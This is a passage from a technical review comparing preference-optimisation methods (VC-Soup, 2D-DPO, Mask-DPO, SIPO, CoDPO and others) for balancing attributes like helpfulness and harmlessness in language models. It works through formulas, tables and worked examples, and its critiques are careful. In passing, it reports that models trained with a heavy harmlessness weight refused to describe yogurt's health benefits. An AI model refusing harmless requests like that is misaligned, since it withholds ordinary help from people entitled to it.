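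MAESTRO, a method from the same researchers, also puts weights in the prompt but uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. During training, it shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards the weights for which the current model earns the lowest weighted reward. Training one model took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for the 11 separate models, and its fronts were as good or better. On the weights it served worst, its weighted reward for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, while the best baseline in that comparison scored 0.41. However, a low reward may only mean that two attributes are hard to combine, so the method could focus training on weights where little improvement is possible.

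### Merging models trained on different values

DPO soups also let users change the weights after training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, argue that averaging the specialists works badly because they learn from pairs on which the attributes conflict. They use reward models to measure how much better the chosen response is on each attribute, put the gaps g₁, …, g_n on a common scale, and calculate

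consistency = (g₁ + … + g_n) / ( √n · √(g₁² + … + g_n²) )

A preference pair has a consistency of 1 when its attribute gaps are equal and positive, and 0.19 when they are 2, −2 and 1. VC-Soup discards pairs whose consistency falls below a threshold, trains one DPO model per attribute on the rest and averages the models. The table shows reward-model scores for Llama 2 7B with a threshold of 0.7. With two attributes, this threshold removes almost every pair on which the attributes conflict.

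| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness specialist, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of these two models | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness specialist, consistent pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness specialist, consistent pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| VC-Soup | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Filtering the training data for consistent pairs seems to matter more than merging, since the helpfulness specialist trained on those pairs beat the ordinary soup on both attributes before any merging. GPT-4 preferred VC-Soup's responses to every baseline's on each attribute, although the test set had only 200 prompts. With honesty as a third attribute, VC-Soup had the highest average score, 2.39, compared with 1.42 for weighted losses and 0.96 for MODPO, but weighted losses did better on harmlessness.

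The filter has a serious drawback for users with different priorities, because it shrinks the gap between the two specialists from 4.0 to 0.8 points on helpfulness and from 3.7 to 0.6 on harmlessness. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that stricter filtering shortens the front. VC-Soup therefore looks more useful for finding one good compromise than for offering people a wide choice.

### What can a weighted sum reach?

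*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss parts of a non-convex front, and adjusts the weights during reinforcement learning instead. This objection doesn't apply if training can produce any random mixture of behaviours, because the achievable average rewards then form a convex set. The same holds with a KL penalty, because a mixture's divergence from the reference model is never more than the average divergence of its parts.

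A real network may not be able to represent every mixture, and averaging two models' parameters doesn't generally mix their behaviour, so *Which Preferences to Train On?* calls the convexity assumption an idealisation for any single model. The argument also fails if an application always returns the most probable response, because it then can't alternate between two answers to the same prompt. The first version of Ren and colleagues' *HyperDPO* added a penalty that pushes the losses on the attributes into the proportions set by the weights, which may help the model reach non-convex parts of the front.

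Weights may be awkward to use even when they can reach every point. Suppose only helpfulness and correctness count, response A scores 2 higher than response B on helpfulness and 2 lower on correctness, and the reference model gives each response equally often. With β at 0.1, the best model gives A 12% of the time when helpfulness has a weight of 0.45, and 88% of the time when it has a weight of 0.55. Outside that narrow range, changing the weight makes little difference. The switch from one response to the other happens at different weights for different prompts, so average scores change more gradually than the answer to any one prompt.

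### Minimum levels instead of weights

MOPO, the constrained method that Agnihotri proposes, lets a developer set minimum levels b₂, …, b_K instead of weights. It maximises

average(r₁) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average(r_k) ≥ b_k for every other attribute k

If the model easily meets a threshold, the weight implied by that threshold drops to zero. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, a conference paper on MOPO, reports simple update formulas that work directly on pairwise preferences.

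Agnihotri sees it as a drawback that other methods ask users for a weight vector, and aims to approximate the Pareto front with a single model that has several output heads. Thresholds suit attributes for which a developer wants the same standard for everyone. For example, a developer could set a minimum for safety and let users choose their own balance between detail and brevity. But the minimum applies to the average score across answers, so individual answers can still fall below it.

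### Can people use the controls?

It is unclear whether people can state their weights. The evaluations of MO-ODPO, COS-DPO and MAESTRO stepped through a grid of weights automatically, so they show how the models' outputs change with the weights but not whether the weights would match what a person wants. The effect of asking for "80% harmless" also depends on the scale of the harmlessness scores, which users don't see.

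*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers the attribute weights from each prompt, so users don't have to set them. It could then weight the attributes differently for a medical question than for a request for a joke. But two people who type the same question would get the same weights, so the method needs information beyond the prompt to serve their different tastes.

Users might also get the balance they want by asking for it in the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that putting weights in the prompt of the untrained starting model barely changed its responses. A MAESTRO model trained on one pair of attributes covered a range four to five times as wide on another pair, with only the wording of the prompt changed. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to follow stated weights in general. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so the model could have followed that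 weight alone. The starting model was also based on Llama 2, from 2023. Current models follow instructions much better, so prompting alone may now compare better with MAESTRO.

Changing one weight rarely changes one attribute alone. Because the weights sum to one, raising one lowers at least one other. The attributes also conflict. On a sample of ordinary responses, the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked two responses in the same order only 26% of the time. Asked about animals to hunt for fun, MAESTRO's model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

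A control may also change something other than what its name suggests. The humour score in the MAESTRO experiments is higher for brief, casual replies, so a user who asks for more humour may just get shorter answers. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained on Anthropic's HH data refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalised them.

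## Does it help to score each sentence as well as each attribute?

The attribute scores discussed so far each apply to a whole response, but a long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences. DPO can't use information about which sentences are correct, because it sums the log probabilities of a response's tokens and its loss gives every token the same weight. In the summer and winter example, the first sentence of the rejected response B is true and the second is false, but DPO penalises both equally.

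Responses often contain both good and bad sentences. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model score every sentence in a set of preference pairs. In the rejected responses, 66% of sentences got the top score for correctness, compared with 79% in the chosen ones. About a fifth of the chosen responses contained at least one sentence that scored 0 or 1 out of 4.

The idea of training on finer feedback comes from reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) created QA-Feedback, the dataset later used to test MODPO. Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in an answer, the same as to compare four answers. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error and gave the language model rewards during an answer as well as at the end. People judged its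 answers better overall than those of a model trained on ordinary preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A simpler experiment with GPT-2 used toxicity as the only attribute, so it tested only the effect of where rewards were given. One reward per response lowered the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, and a reward after every sentence lowered it to 0.081.

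### Scoring every sentence on five attributes

2D-DPO extends DPO to use a score for each sentence on each attribute. Its dataset, HelpSteer-2D, uses prompts and responses from HelpSteer2. Li and colleagues split the responses into sentences and had GPT-4o score each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They used a separate prompt for each attribute so that one score would not influence another.

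Five people then checked the model's scores on 500 items, and a score counted as wrong if at least three of them objected. Accuracy ranged from 85% for completeness to 99% for safety. This was a lenient test, because the reviewers could already see the scores they were judging. The safety figure also means little, since about 99% of the sentences were safe and labelling every sentence safe would have been about as accurate.

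Completeness is an odd attribute to score by sentence. Under the instructions, each sentence's score reflects how complete the answer is up to that point and can't be lower than the previous sentence's, so it depends partly on the sentence's position.

### DPO one token at a time

To use these scores, Li and colleagues start from a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues, which treats each token as a separate decision. Write s_t for the prompt plus the text before token y_t, and V(s_t) for the value of that position, meaning the reward that the best model can expect from there on, minus the KL penalty. The best model then satisfies

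β log[ π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A token has a high log ratio if it earns reward itself or improves the prospects for the rest of the response. Adding up this equation over a whole response cancels every value except the first:

total reward = V(s_0) + Σ_t β log[ π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ]

Both responses start from the same position s_0, the prompt, so V(s_0) cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as β log Z(x) did in the original derivation. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

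*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a response, concludes that models trained on preferences may already contain information about how much credit each part deserves, as a by-product of training. But the equation describes the best model, and one label per pair provides little evidence about individual tokens. When Li and colleagues examined one answer, a DPO model gave high scores to both some good tokens and some bad ones.

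### The 2D-DPO loss

2D-DPO multiplies each sentence's log ratio by a coefficient based on its scores. The first step combines the five scores into a weighted total, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others. If the shorter response has N sentences, the method keeps the N highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the N lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one. It pairs the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected sentence, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Each pair has its own DPO loss:

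loss = − Σ_k log σ( β · a_k · S(A_k) − β · b_k · S(B_k) ), for k from 1 to N

Here A_k and B_k are the sentences in pair k, S is the sum of the log ratios of a sentence's tokens, and a_k and b_k are the coefficients.

Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for reducing several scores to a weighted sum, but their own method, 2D-DPO, does the same for each sentence. With their weights, a perfectly clear sentence that scores 3 for correctness counts the same as an incomprehensible one that scores 4, other things being equal. The method therefore scores each attribute separately but trains on the combined score, and changing the weights requires retraining the model.

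The theory behind the coefficients is also incomplete. The researchers argue that β can vary from token to token, so a sentence's score can rescale it. This works if β depends only on the text so far. But a sentence's score depends on words after its first token, and two responses to the same prompt can start with different scores, so V(s_0) no longer cancels exactly. Pairing sentences causes a similar problem because the two sentences follow different text. The loss may still work well in practice, but it doesn't follow from DPO's objective.

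### An example with two sentences in each response

Response C in the summer and winter example is correct and clear. Suppose it reads, "The Earth's axis is tilted. In summer our half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so sunlight is stronger and the days are longer." C is the chosen response and B the rejected one. Each has two sentences, so the method keeps all four sentences.

The code in the paper's appendix rescales scores from 0–4 to 1–2, then divides each sentence's total by the average for the kept sentences in the same response. The coefficients below are calculated from invented scores. In ordinary DPO, they would all be 1.

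| Sentence | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Completeness | Clarity | Weighted total | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, first | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| C, second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.04 |
| B, first (true) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.18 |
| B, second (false) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The coefficients make sense for C, whose better sentence gets the larger push upwards. They are the wrong way round for B, because a higher score always means a larger coefficient, so at the start of training the loss pushes the true sentence down 45% harder than the false one. This contradicts the paper's gradient analysis, in which the better parts of a rejected response receive less optimisation. Subtracting the rejected scores from 4 before rescaling them would fix this, and in the example it would swap B's two coefficients. The scores can't have been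 reversed before they reached the code, since the code selects the lowest-scoring rejected sentences to penalise.

The error has a limited effect because coefficients within one response differ by at most a factor of two. Sentence selection also works in the intended direction. If the chosen response were A, which has only one sentence, the method would keep B's false sentence in the loss and drop its true one. But when the rejected response is no longer than the chosen one, all of its sentences stay in the loss. Li and colleagues didn't test selection and coefficients separately, so any benefit could come mostly from selection.

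### What the experiments found

The researchers compared ordinary DPO with two versions of their method. One, called 1D-DPO, used sentence scores for helpfulness only, and the other used all five attributes.

| Method | Qwen2-7B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Qwen2-7B: MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
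| Starting model | 25.1 | 30.7 | 7.31 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.25 |
| DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
| Sentence scores, five attributes | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

On Arena-Hard, the full method beat DPO by 0.9 points on one model and 1.1 on the other, but the 95% intervals extend about 2 points either side of each score. Using five attributes instead of one accounts for only 0.5 and 0.3 points of those gains. The five-attribute version came first in all six columns, which is mildly encouraging, but the columns cover only two pairs of trained models.

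No run used the five attributes without splitting the response into sentences, so the results can't show whether scoring each whole response on those attributes would have worked as well. The extra attributes may have helped simply because they included correctness, which had the largest weight.

β mattered more than the method. Across five values of β, 2D-DPO's Arena-Hard score on Qwen ranged from 27.4 to 30.3. With β at 0.1, 2D-DPO scored 29.2, slightly below DPO's score with β at 0.2, which was the setting used in the main comparison.

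The gain was larger on a Llama model that had been trained on example responses but not on preferences. 2D-DPO won 6.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons and DPO won 3.7%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The researchers did not run the helpfulness-only version on this model, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from scoring sentences and how much from scoring attributes. They also graded answers to AlpacaEval prompts on each of the five attributes. 2D-DPO scored highest on all five, but hardly differed from the other methods on safety and correctness. The grading used the same instructions that had produced the training scores, which probably favoured 2D-DPO.

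### Masking true and false sentences

A cleaner test of sentence-level training concerns a single attribute, factual correctness. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, label each sentence as correct or incorrect, and choose the response with the larger share of correct sentences. Their loss then leaves out the incorrect sentences of the chosen response and the correct sentences of the rejected one:

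loss = −log σ( β · Σ S(correct sentences in A) − β · Σ S(incorrect sentences in B) )

In the example, this would raise the probability of both of C's sentences and lower that of B's false sentence, without directly changing that of B's true sentence. It avoids the problem with 2D-DPO's coefficients.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the mask under the same settings and tested it on 177 questions about new topics. The table shows the percentage of correct statements according to two automatic evaluators, averaged over five repetitions for the trained models.

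| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 77.5% | 25.6% |

ANAH-v2 labelled the training data as well as evaluating the results, so the gain of 2.1 points on FactScore is better evidence of the mask's effect. Both evaluators counted more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones, so the masked model didn't improve merely by saying less. On a separate biography-writing test, however, the average number of correct facts fell from 16.8 for the starting model to 12.2, and the percentage of facts that were correct rose only because errors fell by a larger proportion.

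Which model wrote the responses mattered more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues kept the mask but trained on another model's responses, the ANAH-v2 score was only 59.4%.

These results support sentence-level training where faults are easy to locate. They don't confirm that scoring each sentence on several attributes helps. The more recent methods below don't confirm it either, because none of them trains on several attribute scores per sentence.

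### Using the location of a fault to create better pairs

Developers can also use detailed feedback to write new responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages that they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version became the chosen response in a pair with the version before it. Highlighting and comparing two responses took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than comparing them alone.

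People compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

| Training pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Two original responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| Original response and a version with one edit | 1525 |
| Original response and the fully edited version | 1612 |
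| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary ranking corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. It is barely statistically significant because the test used 40 prompts. The 22-point gap between the last two rows is not significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from a much better chosen response rather than from isolating each fault in its own pair. Ordinary DPO also sometimes collapsed when trained on pairs that differ by a single edit. For every set of edited pairs, a different loss did best in validation.

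Annotators rarely agreed on the exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues regard this as variety rather than error, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on the boundaries of errors, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. A sentence may therefore be about the smallest unit that people can label consistently.

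For mathematical reasoning, the natural unit is a step. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts it with a correct step that continues the same text. It does not penalise the earlier steps. Because both continuations start from the same position, the values cancel as they do for whole responses, so this pairing fits the theory better than 2D-DPO's. It requires finding the error and generating new continuations, which is more practical for a proof than for hiking advice.

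### Weighting tokens without new labels

Token-level methods try to get a similar benefit from ordinary preference pairs by weighting each token. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) lists several sources for these weights, including a token's position in the response, distances between the model's internal representations of tokens, and differences between two models' probabilities for a token. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, update the weights throughout training using the model's own signals. They report improvements over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. These best-case gains are far larger than those 2D-DPO achieved with its sentence scores.

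Gains of this kind can shrink when other researchers repeat the comparison. Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs using DPO, three existing token-level methods and their own method. They averaged scores over three runs on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.9 |
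| AAO | 40.5 |
| TI-DPO | 40.9 |
| DPO | 41.0 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.3 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 |

Two of the three existing methods did slightly worse than DPO, and the third gained only 0.3 points. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the methods might still improve the style or helpfulness of conversation.

GAW-PO, the researchers' own method, changes only the penalties on rejected tokens. For each one, it calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make the token more likely, and compares this with the change that would make chosen responses more likely. If the two are similar, penalising the token would also make good responses less likely, so the token gets a smaller weight. The weight is

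w_t = σ( −s_t / max|s| )

where s_t measures the similarity and max|s| is its largest absolute value in that response. The weights therefore run from 0.27 to 0.73, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from penalising rejected responses less.

The improvement was uneven. GAW-PO scored 4.4 points higher than DPO on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but 3.5 points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its advantage grew when the researchers lowered β, which allowed the model to move further from the reference model. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its ability, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8, higher than DPO at any β tested. A comparison at the usual β of 0.1 may therefore understate the value of deciding which parts of a rejected response to penalise. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU hours,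 compared with 40 for a training run, but it required no sentence or attribute labels, and the weights were reused in every later run.

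## What should be done with pairs on which the attributes disagree?

Sentence scores can show where a response goes wrong, but they don't determine which response should be preferred when each is better on a different attribute. Suppose a wrestler asks how to lose five kilos before Saturday's weigh-in. Response A is a detailed plan that includes drinking nothing for two days. Response B advises against trying and suggests seeing a doctor. Annotators judging helpfulness would choose A, and those judging safety would choose B.

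If a dataset contains many such pairs, each labelled for one attribute, similar pairs push the model in opposite directions. As with repeated labels for a single pair, the result depends on the share of labels that favour A, the dangerous plan, and so on how many labels of each kind the developer happened to collect. If half favour A, the model keeps the reference model's odds. If three quarters do and β is 0.1, DPO would eventually multiply the odds of A by about 59,000. If one quarter do, it would divide them by the same factor.

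### How common conflicts are

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict in 54% of BeaverTails pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. In HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, the share of conflicting pairs rises from 12% with three attributes to 18% with five. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, found that attribute scores conflict with overall scores in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples.

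These rates depend on how conflict is defined. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, report a conflict between helpfulness and safety in only 2.5% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset closely related to BeaverTails, but they count a pair with equal safety scores as agreement.

Li and colleagues measured the harm by training models on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicts. The Pareto fronts of both MODPO and DPO soups fell as the share rose. At 90%, the soups were hardly better than the starting model, probably because the two specialists had learned nearly opposite changes, which cancelled out when averaged. But every added conflict replaced a pair on which the attributes agreed, so the experiment shows that conflicts are less useful than agreements, not whether they are worse than no data.

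### Measuring conflict with the DMPO loss

Zhang and colleagues consider a developer who pools several datasets, each labelled for a different attribute. They set the reward in DPO's objective to the average of the K attribute rewards, which is MODPO's weighted sum with every weight equal to 1/K.

MODPO divides the implicit reward difference d by the weight of the labelled attribute k, so here d becomes K · d, and the equal weights drop out of the margin. The loss is therefore

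loss = −log σ( K · d + PD ), where PD = −Σ_{i≠k} [ r_i(x, chosen) − r_i(x, rejected) ]

This loss is called direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO). The added term, preference divergence, is MODPO's margin with its sign reversed.

The divergence (PD) is negative when the other attributes together favour the chosen response and positive when they favour the rejected one. At the start of training, the factor σ(−PD) gives a pair with a divergence of −2 about seven times the influence of one with a divergence of 2.

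In the earlier example, A scored (5, 2, 4) and B scored (3, 4, 3) for helpfulness, correctness and clarity. A clarity label favours A with a divergence of 0, and a helpfulness label favours A with a divergence of 1. A correctness label favours B with a divergence of 3, because B loses on both other attributes. The same pair can therefore count as having no conflict or a severe one, depending on which attribute the annotator judged.

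### Keeping the pairs with most agreement

A pooled dataset has only one attribute label per pair, so the developer has to estimate the other rewards. Zhang and colleagues train a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 30% of the data, with a different system prompt for each attribute. The model then scores each pair on the attributes that its annotator didn't judge. The researchers rescale the score gaps between the two responses, limit each to between −1 and 1, and add them up. With four attributes, they add three gaps, so the divergence runs from −3 to 3.

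Reward models often favour long responses, so the researchers also balance the training pairs by length and add a length penalty. Without these corrections, the final model's answers were 11% longer and its length-controlled win rate was 2.7 points lower.

They train with ordinary DPO, rather than the DMPO loss, on the 30% of pairs with the most negative divergence. Training on a pair widens its implicit reward gap, which lowers the DMPO loss most where the divergence is most negative. They prove that this selection minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the DMPO loss for the whole dataset. Minimising these bounds doesn't guarantee the lowest loss, and the proof assumes that the same limits on how well the model fits its training pairs apply whichever pairs are selected. The theory doesn't determine the 30% figure. When they varied it from 10% to 50%, performance improved quickly and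 then levelled off.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with UltraFeedback's four attributes. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for two versions of the dataset.

| Training data | Share of pairs used | 30% conflict | 10% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| One attribute label per pair | 100% | 16.4% | 21.1% |
| Labels from the overall score | 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
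| Labels from the mean of four attributes | 100% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| One attribute label per pair, with the DMPO loss | 100% | 21.0% | 24.7% |
| Random selection | 30% | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Most positive divergence | 30% | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| Middle values of divergence | 30% | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| Most negative divergence | 30% | 24.7% | 26.1% |

Selection did best in both versions. It took 18.6 GPU hours, including the reward model, compared with 33.6 for DPO on every pair. It also needs only one attribute label per pair, whereas the mean needs four.

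Labelling pairs by the mean of four attributes beat labelling them by the overall score by about two points. This supports measuring attributes separately, but it is not evidence for optimising them separately, because each method gave DPO one label per pair. Selection's lead over the mean is harder to interpret, because no run selected the clearest 30% of the pairs labelled by the mean. In the high-conflict version, a random 30% beat the full dataset, so some of the gain may come from training on less of this data.

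Training on the pairs with the most positive divergence made the model worse than before. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong confirmation that developers should discard such pairs. But the result was just as bad in the low-conflict version, where at most a third of the selected pairs could be conflicts. High divergence must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps wrong or almost arbitrary labels.

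### What the simulated conflicts leave untested

The researchers created these conflicts artificially. For each prompt, they took the response with the highest mean score and paired it with a random alternative, then kept the label for one attribute and hid the rest. They varied how often they drew each attribute to obtain the different levels of conflict. A conflicting label was effectively one that favoured the response with the lower mean score. Removing such labels helps a model recover the average preference, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model can handle a trade-off that users would settle differently.

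The judges had a similar limitation. GPT-4 had supplied the attribute scores, GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, and Qwen2-Max judged five other test sets. Both judges gave overall verdicts, which can hide a loss on one attribute. UltraFeedback also has no safety attribute, so the results provide little evidence about pairs like the wrestler's.

### What filtering throws away

If every attribute favours the same response, that response is preferred whatever the weights, so a controllable model trained only on such pairs could not learn from the labels how to adjust to the weights. Only pairs on which the attributes disagree provide evidence about when one attribute should take priority over another.

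Experiments support this objection. Li and colleagues found that datasets with fewer conflicts gave better but narrower fronts, with less difference between the models at either end. VC-Soup's filter had the same effect. Xu and colleagues found that it brought the two specialists' parameter changes closer in both size and direction. This made the specialists easier to merge, but partly because they had become more alike.

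Filtering by preference divergence can also favour one side of a conflict. Suppose A beats B by the maximum amount on helpfulness, instruction following and detail, but loses by the maximum amount on safety. A helpfulness label for A has a divergence of −1, so the pair might stay in the dataset. A safety label for B has a divergence of 3, so it would be among the first removed. Selection could therefore remove safety labels that count against dangerous answers while keeping some of the helpfulness labels that favour them.

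This happens because the method gives every attribute the same weight, so three of them can outweigh the fourth. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on contextual objectives, reject such trade-offs in some settings. They argue that helpfulness doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable, and that systems should treat active constraints differently from preferences about quality or style.

### Writing a response that is better on both

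A developer can also replace the conflicting pair with pairs on which the attributes agree. Response C might explain how much weight the wrestler can safely lose by Saturday, give a meal plan and suggest entering a heavier class. If C is safer and more helpful than both A and B, the developer can train on C over A and C over B.

*Reward Consistency* (2025) proposes aiming for agreement between the objectives' rewards when constructing preference data, and supports this with a gradient analysis.

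The self-improvement method from Li and colleagues, called SIPO, has the model write the new responses itself:

1. Train one specialist per attribute with DPO.
2. Combine the specialists' next-token predictions with various weights and generate several responses to each prompt.
3. Have the model criticise each response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if its implicit rewards beat those of both originals, according to every specialist and several weighted mixtures of them.
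5. Train the specialists again with DPO, using the new response as chosen and each original as rejected. An extra term keeps the new response probable.

This produced 2,102 accepted responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs. The resulting fronts were better than those of MODPO, DPO soups and weighted losses. The helpfulness reward improved by an average of 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by an average of 3.0 across the BeaverTails tests. The filter in step 4 mattered more than the rewriting. Applying the method to pairs without conflicts brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain comes from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training. But the main comparison didn't include a model trained only on pairs on which the attributes already agreed, so the size of SIPO's benefit over simple filtering is unclear.

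On BeaverTails, an independent reward model rated the new responses much safer than the originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful original. The filter did not detect the drop in helpfulness because it relied on the specialists' own implicit rewards. In one published example, about discouraging people on welfare from having children, the rewrite opens with a sentence about reproductive freedom and leaves most of the original answer unchanged.

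Sometimes no response is better than both originals on every attribute. An answer can't be both shorter and more detailed than the two originals, and BeaverTails' annotators judged helpfulness without regard to safety, so a safe answer to a dangerous request may never be rated as helpful as a complete set of instructions. The new pairs also don't show how A compares with B, but adding the original comparisons back made SIPO's results worse.

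### Keeping the conflict as a signal

Another approach is to tell the model which output won on each attribute. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) does this for image generation with a method called MCDPO. It outperformed a filter that avoided conflicts by discarding 82% of the data. Trained only on conflicting pairs, MCDPO averaged 77.0 across the reward measures, compared with 66.7 for ordinary DPO trained on a random sample. Ordinary DPO did 11.5% worse when trained on conflicting pairs than on the random sample. Telling the model which image won on each dimension thus made otherwise harmful pairs useful, although this may not carry over to language.

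Liu and Yan keep conflicts but reduce their influence. Their method, CoDPO, handles a preference that may conflict with a separate criterion, such as safety or brevity. Before training, it calculates

ratio = (total criterion gap in agreeing pairs) / (total criterion gap in conflicting pairs)

If the ratio is at least 1, the agreeing pairs will probably offset the conflicts, so ordinary DPO is enough. Otherwise, CoDPO reduces the weight on conflicts until their average weight equals the ratio. A conflict with a gap of size g gets a weight of exp(−(g/τ)⁸), where τ sets the cutoff. A conflict with a gap of half τ keeps 99.6% of its weight, and one with a gap of 1.5τ keeps almost none. During training, CoDPO also shifts the DPO margin to weaken updates on the remaining conflicts.

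In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the longer response in 57% of pairs, and the ratio was 0.71. The ratio correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would make the criterion worse on all six datasets tested. Liu and Yan also found that, on four of these datasets, removing every conflicting pair kept only 7% to 41% of DPO's improvement in predicting the preferred response. However, this measure is unfair to filtering because it includes the pairs that filtering removed.

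The evidence that CoDPO improves on DPO is weaker. On HelpSteer2, DPO raised the expected length by 20 characters in one of the paper's comparisons and by 59 in another, while CoDPO raised it by 19. A judge model rated 75.5% of comparisons between the two methods' answers as ties.

### The wrestler's pair under each method

| Method | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|
| DPO on pooled labels | A or B wins, depending on which attribute the annotator judged |
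| DPO on an average score | A or B wins, depending on the weights |
| DMPO | The label stays but has less influence if the other attributes oppose it |
| Selection by preference divergence | The pair usually drops out, but a label for A may survive if other attributes outvote safety |
| SIPO | C over A and C over B replace the pair |
| CoDPO, with safety as the criterion | A preference for A keeps its weight if the safety gap is small and loses nearly all of it if the gap is large |
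| Conditioning on attributes or weights | The model learns to give A when helpfulness takes priority and B when safety does |

Conditioning preserves the most information, and it suits conflicts that users may reasonably settle for themselves, such as whether an answer should be brief or detailed. In the wrestler example, however, it would teach the model to recommend two days without water whenever the weight on helpfulness was high enough. A developer who treats safety as a minimum requirement should instead mark B as chosen or, if possible, write C and check it with a judge that was not used to generate it.

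## Does richer feedback produce better models in fair comparisons?

Many of the methods described so far change the feedback and also the number of training pairs, the responses in those pairs, or the cost of the labels. To credit an improvement to richer feedback, researchers have to hold these other factors constant and vary only what the annotator recorded.

### What to hold constant

Both models should learn from the same prompts and the same pool of responses, labelled by the same people or judge model. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning both training runs, because in several earlier experiments, changing β or the trust in the ratings affected the result more than changing the method did.

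A fair comparison should also use the same number of judgements for each method. Scoring four attributes takes four judgements per response, and averaging several judgements reduces error even if they all measure the same thing. Suppose one response is half a point better than another, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. One overall score per response then ranks the two correctly 64% of the time, while an average of four overall scores does so 76% of the time. Four attribute scores per response should therefore be compared with four overall scores per response, or with one overall score per response on four times as many pairs.

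Finally, the test has to be large enough. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. On Arena-Hard, for example, 2D-DPO's lead over DPO was within the margin of error.

### An experiment that would separate the benefits

Attribute scores might help by producing a more accurate overall label, by identifying better pairs to train on, or by letting the loss treat the attributes separately. Scoring one set of responses both by attribute and overall would be enough to distinguish these three explanations.

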